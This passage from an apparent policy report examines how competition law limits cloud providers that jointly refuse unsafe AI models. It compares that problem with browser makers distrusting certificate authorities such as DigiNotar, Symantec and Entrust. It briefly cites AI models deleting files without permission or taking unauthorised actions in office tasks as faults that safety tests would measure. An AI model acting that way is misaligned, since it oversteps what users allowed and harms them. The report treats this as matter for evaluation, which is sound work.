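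Two outside briefs criticise Boyle's reasoning. *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* summarises a brief from the American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, that supports neither side. The institute argues that Boyle conflated whether the boycott harmed competition with whether X was the right party to sue over it. It thinks X was the right party, but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that a boycott's victim can sue even if none of its competitors took part. He cites the engineers, the dentists and the Washington lawyers as groups whose agreements harmed the people they dealt with. But the government brought all three cases, so they did not decide when a private victim can sue. If X wins its appeal, a developer that several companies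 refuse will find it easier to sue them.

### Which case the clouds would resemble

A shared safety standard among competing clouds would look more like the agencies' Brand Safety Floor than the advertisers' boycott. Clouds choose models for other companies to use, as the agencies chose websites for their clients. Clouds also compete on safety, and Microsoft, for example, planned to rank the models in its catalogue partly by safety. If all the clouds adopted the same pass mark, none could win customers by being stricter or testing better. Even a minimum standard that left each cloud free to do more might not satisfy the FTC, since the agencies' standard was also a minimum.

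Boyle's ruling would give cloud providers little protection from a private lawsuit either. One of her reasons was that X had not accused any competitor of organising the boycott to corner the market, but several cloud providers compete directly with the developers they might refuse. She also distinguished GARM from the lumber retailers in a 1914 Supreme Court case, who had jointly blacklisted wholesalers that sold directly to the public. GARM did not buy advertising space from X and resell it, she wrote in a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*. Cloud providers do resell models, and developers also sell directly to the providers' customers, so the providers look more like the retailers. Banks buying a chatbot for their own staff would be much closer to X's advertisers.

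Cloud providers would have an important advantage over the agencies, because the FTC objected to political judgements, and a test of whether a model deletes files without permission has little to do with politics. A test for political bias or misinformation would be much riskier. *FTC Focus* predicts more scrutiny of any industry whose members use a shared ethical standard to shut out particular companies.

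They also stress how much the FTC relied on ordinary emails and slides. One answer in a review of GARM's first three years was that agencies "collaborate not compete on safety". People in AI often say similar things with pride, and regulators could use such statements as evidence against a cloud provider.

### Four designs, from safest to riskiest

Companies that want to refuse unsafe models can coordinate to different degrees. The legal risk rises with the degree of coordination.

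| Design | What the companies agree on | Legal risk in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate decisions on public test results | Nothing | Low |
| Independent certifier | At most, to pay for the tests | Low to moderate |
| Common standard | How safe a model must be | Moderate to high |
| Agreement to refuse | Which models to turn away | High |

If the UK AI Security Institute publishes a bad result for a model and four cloud providers separately decide to drop it, they have probably broken no law, because parallel decisions are not an agreement. Publication could still make widespread refusal much more likely. In the earlier example, if it raised each company's chance of refusing from 20% to 50%, the chance that at least six of the ten refuse would rise from 0.6% to 38%. The main legal risk is in what the companies say to each other. An executive who tells a conference that their company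 will drop the model if its competitors do has made an offer, and the FTC can treat an invitation to collude as illegal even if nobody responds.

**An independent certifier** could test each model and publish whether it passes, while each cloud provider decides what to do about a failure. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps out bias from members who would gain by stifling competition. In that case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code.

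The certifier can also be liable. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer used its safety code to cast doubt on a rival's boiler part. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in developers and make their own models, so they should not choose the certifier's testers or vote on its results.

Agreeing on a common standard is riskier because the clouds themselves decide what counts as safe enough, though browser makers have worked with shared rules for website certificates for years. Clouds could reduce the risk by agreeing only on how to measure a fault, such as how often a model takes unauthorised actions in a set of office tasks. Each cloud would then choose its own pass mark, and customers could still compare the marks.

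An agreement to refuse a named model, or any model that fails a safety test, is the classic group boycott. It is also the best way to stop each company from waiting for the others to act. Hospitals with a small share of the market might be able to defend such an agreement, but large cloud providers should expect a lawsuit.

The FTC's exception for clients' own lists suggests that a cloud could let each customer hide every model that lacks a certificate. Thousands of banks and hospitals might switch on the filter, and developers of uncertified models would lose those customers without any agreement among the clouds. But the customers would have to decide separately, so each would still have little reason to refuse a model to protect outsiders.

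Competitors may also jointly ask the government to ban a model, because US law generally protects joint lobbying even when its aim is to restrict competition.

### How buyers' agreements differ from developers' agreements

Most writing on AI safety and competition law concerns agreements among developers. O'Keefe suggests that a professional body of AI engineers could adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe AI, much as medical bodies forbid unscientific treatments. O'Keefe argues that a court might assess such a rule under the rule of reason, but does not claim that the engineers would win. The argument partly depends on the engineers having no financial interest in the rule. Cloud providers would have a financial interest, because they earn fees on some models and own others.

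Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses, the risk is greater, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product. If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might find it illegal per se. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

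The same trade-off applies to buyers, but they have a better chance of being judged under the rule of reason. Developers that pause together limit their own output, which courts usually treat as harshly as price-fixing, while buyers that refuse a model leave its developer free to make it and sell it to others. Buyers can also more easily argue that their agreement gives customers a better product.

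A developer that loses billions of dollars to a joint refusal can afford to sue and would know exactly whom to sue. A joint pause spreads its costs over many customers, each of whom loses little, but it can still lead to a lawsuit. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow AI development.

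### Proposals for a safe harbour

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses several safe harbours for AI developers. A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It already guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow temporary restrictions tied to a specific danger.
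- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption of this kind for AI in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- The FTC and the Justice Department could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and were preparing new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).
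- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

AI developers wanted more than this, and in autumn 2026 they asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is not against all guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

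Competition experts were also sceptical when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them about agreements among AI firms to slow or coordinate releases. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought that letting regulators trade competition for safety would invite similar requests for many other causes. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

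These proposals would help intermediaries with testing and warnings more than with refusal. Cloud providers that tested models together could probably use the existing research law. An exemption for sharing threats might also let one provider warn the others about a fault, if Congress wrote it to cover cloud providers as well as developers. None of the proposals would clearly protect an agreement to drop the model afterwards. Guidance could also help if it stated that cloud providers may rely on the same certifier as long as each decides for itself what to list.

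Felstead's simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Congress could similarly forbid cloud providers to list any model that fails a government test. The providers would then not need to agree with each other, and none could win customers by listing a model that the others refused.

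## Refusals by buyers in other industries

Only a few refusals of AI models are publicly known, and most are too recent to show how developers will respond in the long run. Browser makers have a longer history of rejecting suppliers. Since 2011 they have dropped several certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, and most of the best-known of those dropped then left the business. Browser makers don't buy certificates, but they decide which ones their users can rely on, much as app stores decide which apps people can install.

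### How browsers decide which websites to trust

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. It looks for a certificate, a small file that ties the site's address to an encryption key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser opens the page normally if the signature traces back to an authority in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts. Otherwise it shows a full-page warning.

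Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020) report in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* that root stores typically contain hundreds of trusted entries, each of which can vouch for any website. An attacker who breaks into one small certificate authority can therefore impersonate Google.

Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keep the main lists of trusted certificate authorities. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains that Safari and Microsoft Edge use the lists in Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems, while Google keeps its own for Android and Chrome. Each company sets its own rules for adding and removing authorities.

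A browser maker can withdraw trust in three ways:

- It can block particular keys, which in Chrome takes effect without an update or a restart.
- It can set a cut-off date. Older certificates keep working until they expire, but newer ones trigger the warning.
- It can remove the authority altogether, which breaks every site that still uses one of its certificates.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The American security company VASCO bought it for €10m in January 2011, according to *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.* (Lamandé, 2011).

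Five months later, a hacker got into DigiNotar's network. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed the break-in. The intruder first forged a certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, cancelled the forgeries it knew about and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a forged certificate for Google, which someone posted online on 28 August. Attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

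Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted certificate issuers within days. It gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011). DigiNotar had known about some of the forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. Nobody could tell how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them. Fox-IT later identified 531 forged certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with logs stored on the hacked servers.

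When Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, it at first exempted those issued for Dutch government sites. The government, a large DigiNotar customer, had asked for the exemption because it believed those certificates were safe. It changed its mind after an audit, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt in September 2011. Frantzen (2011) reported the ruling in *Diginotar declared bankrupt* on the 20th, 23 days after the forged Google certificate appeared online. VASCO, DigiNotar's owner, said its other security businesses were unaffected, according to International Business Times. The browsers' refusal made DigiNotar's certificates nearly useless on the public web, but the company also lost the confidence of the Dutch government, so the refusal may not have been the only cause of its collapse.

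Mozilla treated Comodo, a larger authority, very differently. Comodo had also issued bad certificates after a break-in earlier that year, but it caught and reported them immediately. Mozilla blocked those certificates and kept Comodo on its list. Some readers of Mozilla's post thought this was too lenient. Another reader replied that removing Comodo would teach authorities never to admit a mistake.

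AI intermediaries face the same problem. If a cloud provider refused GPT-6 Astra because of faults reported in its system card, but sold a model whose developer had published nothing, it would encourage developers not to disclose faults.

### Symantec

Symantec's certificate business was much bigger than DigiNotar's and included well-known brands such as VeriSign and GeoTrust. The first signs of serious trouble were test certificates its staff had issued for other people's websites, including Google's.

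In 2015 Symantec reported 23 such certificates. Google then found several more using only "a few minutes of work" and Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec announced another 2,622, more than a hundred times its first count. Google told Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, explain why it had missed so many and submit to an outside audit.

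That was voice, Hirschman's term for complaining instead of leaving, and it did not restore confidence. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to more questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security weaknesses at these organisations for some time.

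After months of public debate, Google planned to phase out trust in Symantec's existing systems.

1. From 1 December 2017, Symantec would hand the issuing of certificates to an independent operator. Chrome would reject new ones from the old systems.
2. In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates from before June 2016, when Google's logging requirement took effect.
3. In October 2018, it would reject nearly everything that remained.

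Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the withdrawal as the result of a consensus across browsers.

Symantec sold its website security business instead of rebuilding its systems while another operator ran the service. DigiCert, a competitor, paid $950m in cash plus about 30% of its own shares and took over on 31 October 2017, according to DigiCert and Symantec's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec's Website Security and Related PKI Solutions* (2017). Reuters' *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) described the sale as a way out of the feud with Google.

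The refusal put the business under more trusted management without stranding customers, since DigiCert promised to replace the affected certificates for free. Symantec's shareholders still received close to a billion dollars. It is hard to say how much the refusal cost them without knowing what the business would have sold for otherwise.

### Entrust

Browser makers dropped the certificate authority Entrust in 2024, though there was no sign of a break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of public incident reports showing that Entrust had broken rules and failed to keep promises. Google's policy requires an authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and Google no longer thought Entrust did.

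Entrust was disappointed, and in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) it blamed the problem on a misreading of the industry's rules. It said its attempt to fix the problem had led to further errors, which were unrelated to security. That may be true, but a certificate authority's main job is to follow such rules exactly.

Mozilla had asked Entrust for a repair plan with concrete steps, a timetable and measurable targets. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) says Entrust's plan was not meaningfully different from promises the company had made in 2020 and broken. Mozilla decided to reject Entrust certificates issued after 30 November 2024. According to DigiCert, Google's cut-off was 11 November and Apple's was 15 November.

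When Mozilla announced its date, one participant in the discussion asked why it didn't match Google's, since different dates are harder for website owners. But different dates look like separate decisions, which carry less legal risk than an agreement.

Entrust tried to stay in the market by arranging to vet customers for SSL.com, another authority, which would issue the certificates. This was a form of diversion, but Mozilla supported it because SSL.com would be responsible for any errors. The refusal moved the most sensitive work to a company the browsers still trusted.

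On 29 January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another competitor, for an undisclosed price (Entrust, 2025). Entrust presented the sale as a chance to concentrate on other products, but the timing suggests that the browsers' decisions mattered a great deal. It finished moving its customers in September (Entrust, 2025).

The cut-off dates protected existing customers in browsers, but not necessarily in other software. Ayer pointed out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many Linux and open-source programs also use Mozilla's list. A refusal can therefore affect people who have never used the refuser's product.

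### Chunghwa Telecom and eMudhra

In 2025 Google alone decided that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, citing a pattern of concerning behaviour over the previous year. Focus Taiwan reported that Chunghwa said it had been slow to adjust some procedures to Chrome's new requirements, had since fixed them, and hoped to finish the work needed to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026. Safari and Edge users were unaffected. One browser's rules were enough to make Chunghwa change its procedures, but Google did not reverse its decision after the fixes.

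The most recent refusal came much faster. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that the Indian certificate authority eMudhra had created eight signing keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. The researcher proved it by signing a message with each key. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys that day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

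On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business. It lost little revenue by leaving, since the business brought in only about 1% of the total, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The company also said it had cancelled the affected certificate authorities within 14 hours of finding the problem.

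Google still wanted to know whether eMudhra's other keys were safe. It did not get a convincing answer, so it set a cut-off of 16 November for the company's remaining certificates (Chrome Root Program, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, 2026). Google could do this without proving that the other keys were weak, because it was up to eMudhra to show that they were safe.

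The weak keys had existed since April 2025, and none of the four companies had acted on them for 18 months. The public logs helped limit the alarm because they contained no certificates from these keys for that period. This indicated that nobody could have used the keys against a browser that accepts only logged certificates, though other software had no such protection.

### Why a browser's refusal has so much force

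An online shop needs a certificate that works in every major browser, because it can't ask Chrome users to switch to Firefox. The authority that issues the certificate must therefore be on all four major browser makers' lists of trusted authorities. Any one browser maker can exclude an authority from this market, whereas an AI developer needs only one cloud provider willing to serve it.

Website owners can also replace a certificate authority easily. Google told Entrust's customers to choose one of the many others on Chrome's list. If we apply the formula for a developer's loss to an authority, nearly all of its revenue from new website certificates depends on each browser, and it can recover very little of that revenue by another route. An authority therefore loses nearly all of that revenue when one browser refuses it.

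Browser makers lose little by refusing a certificate authority, because they don't take a cut of certificate sales. They do have reason to avoid breaking thousands of websites, since users might blame the browser. Rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date largely removes that worry. This works because public logs timestamp the certificates. Without the timestamps, an authority might evade the cut-off by backdating certificates.

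Written rules make it easier to justify a refusal. Certificate authorities and browser makers belong to an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum, whose Baseline Requirements set out how to issue a certificate. Anyone can check a suspect certificate against those requirements. But Google still has to judge whether an authority brings more value than risk.

One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar post complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent website owners would suffer. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place on its list of trusted certificate authorities, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. The second point is weaker for Chrome, because website owners can't choose which browsers their visitors use.

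### Hospitals and clothing brands

Refusals in other industries show that a supplier's response can easily be mistaken for a safety improvement. In 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, refused to use the cancer drug Zaltrap, and its maker, Sanofi, cut the price. The cut made the drug better value but did not change its effects on patients. If a cloud provider threatened to refuse an AI model, the developer could likewise offer a discount, which may cost it much less than retraining the model.

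In 2021, hospitals also refused Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. Its maker cut the price and later withdrew it. But Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also made a decision about covering the drug, which affected patients even at hospitals willing to use it. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of what the hospitals could have achieved alone.

The Bangladesh Accord is closer to a safety check. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, clothing brands made a binding agreement to stop buying from factories that would not make repairs. This addressed two problems that AI intermediaries also face. A brand had less reason to fear that a competitor would keep buying from a dangerous factory, and a factory knew what it had to do to keep its customers. The brands were also protecting people other than their own staff and customers, which the companies that banned ChatGPT and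 OpenClaw gave little sign of doing. But the brands made this agreement only after a disaster, and a similar pact between large cloud providers would risk being an illegal boycott.

### Which conditions AI intermediaries meet

The table compares the browser cases with the two clearest refusals of Grok. The rules in the fourth column bind the supplier, and none of them required a browser maker, Microsoft or Apple to refuse anything.

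| Case | Who refused | Public evidence | Written rules | Substitutes for customers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Mozilla and other browser makers | A forged Google certificate | Mozilla's policy | Other authorities | Bankruptcy |
| Symantec, 2015–18 | Browser makers, by consensus | Public logs and Symantec's own reports | Industry and browser rules | Other authorities | Sale to DigiCert |
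| Entrust, 2024 | Google, Mozilla and Apple | Years of incident reports | Industry and browser rules | Other authorities | Sale to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa, 2025 | Google | A year of concerning behaviour, according to Google | Chrome's policy | Other authorities | Changed procedures |
| eMudhra, 2026 | All four list keepers | Messages signed with the weak keys | Industry and browser rules | Other authorities | Left the business |
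| Grok 4 on Azure, 2025 | Microsoft | Offensive posts, but no test results until release | No published pass mark | Other models on Azure | Delay and a stronger filter |
| Grok app, 2026 | Apple, by threat | Millions of images on X | Apple's guidelines | Other chatbots | Better but imperfect safeguards |

AI intermediaries most clearly meet the condition on substitutes, since the big catalogues offer several capable models.

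The browsers were so powerful because the supplier needed every one of them. AI developers can usually do without any particular cloud provider, app store or business customer. Apple comes closest to being indispensable, but iPhone users can still reach a chatbot through its website if Apple rejects the app.

Evidence about AI models is also harder to use than evidence about certificates. A log entry is a copy of the certificate itself, so two experts checking it against the rules should usually agree. A system card gives the developer's own test results, and sensible people can disagree about how many violations are too many. Public incident reports would help, especially if they showed whether a developer had kept its earlier promises, as Entrust's reports did.

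The three big clouds share no standard equivalent to the Baseline Requirements for the AI models they list. Apple's rules barely cover deception or hacking, and Microsoft has not published a pass mark for Grok.

Cloud providers also have more to lose than browser makers because they earn fees and own shares in developers. A cloud provider could copy the browser makers' cut-off date by closing a model to new customers while existing ones keep using it. That would still hurt a fast-growing developer, but existing customers would avoid disruption only while the developer kept that version running. A website owner, by contrast, holds its own certificate and can use it until it expires.

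### Cases people remember

These examples probably make refusal look more effective than it is, because people are more likely to remember a certificate authority that collapsed, as DigiNotar did, than one that ignored a warning and carried on.

Suppose refusals succeed 10% of the time, and every success becomes well known but only one failure in twenty does. Out of 1,000 refusals, people would hear about 100 successes and 45 failures, so refusal would seem to work 69% of the time.

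The browser cases also leave it unclear whether browser makers act faster when a supplier is small or when its failings are urgent. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar and eMudhra, which had small certificate businesses, within days or weeks. Symantec's business was much larger, and three years passed between Google's first demands and the planned final cut-off. Browser makers may act more slowly against big suppliers because removing them would break more websites. But DigiNotar's forgeries and eMudhra's exposed keys were also more urgent than most of Symantec's and Entrust's failings.

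A researcher could partly correct for these biases by counting every certificate authority in Mozilla's public incident tracker, including those that repaired a fault quietly or faced no penalty. A similar count for AI would miss many private warnings like Apple's to xAI.
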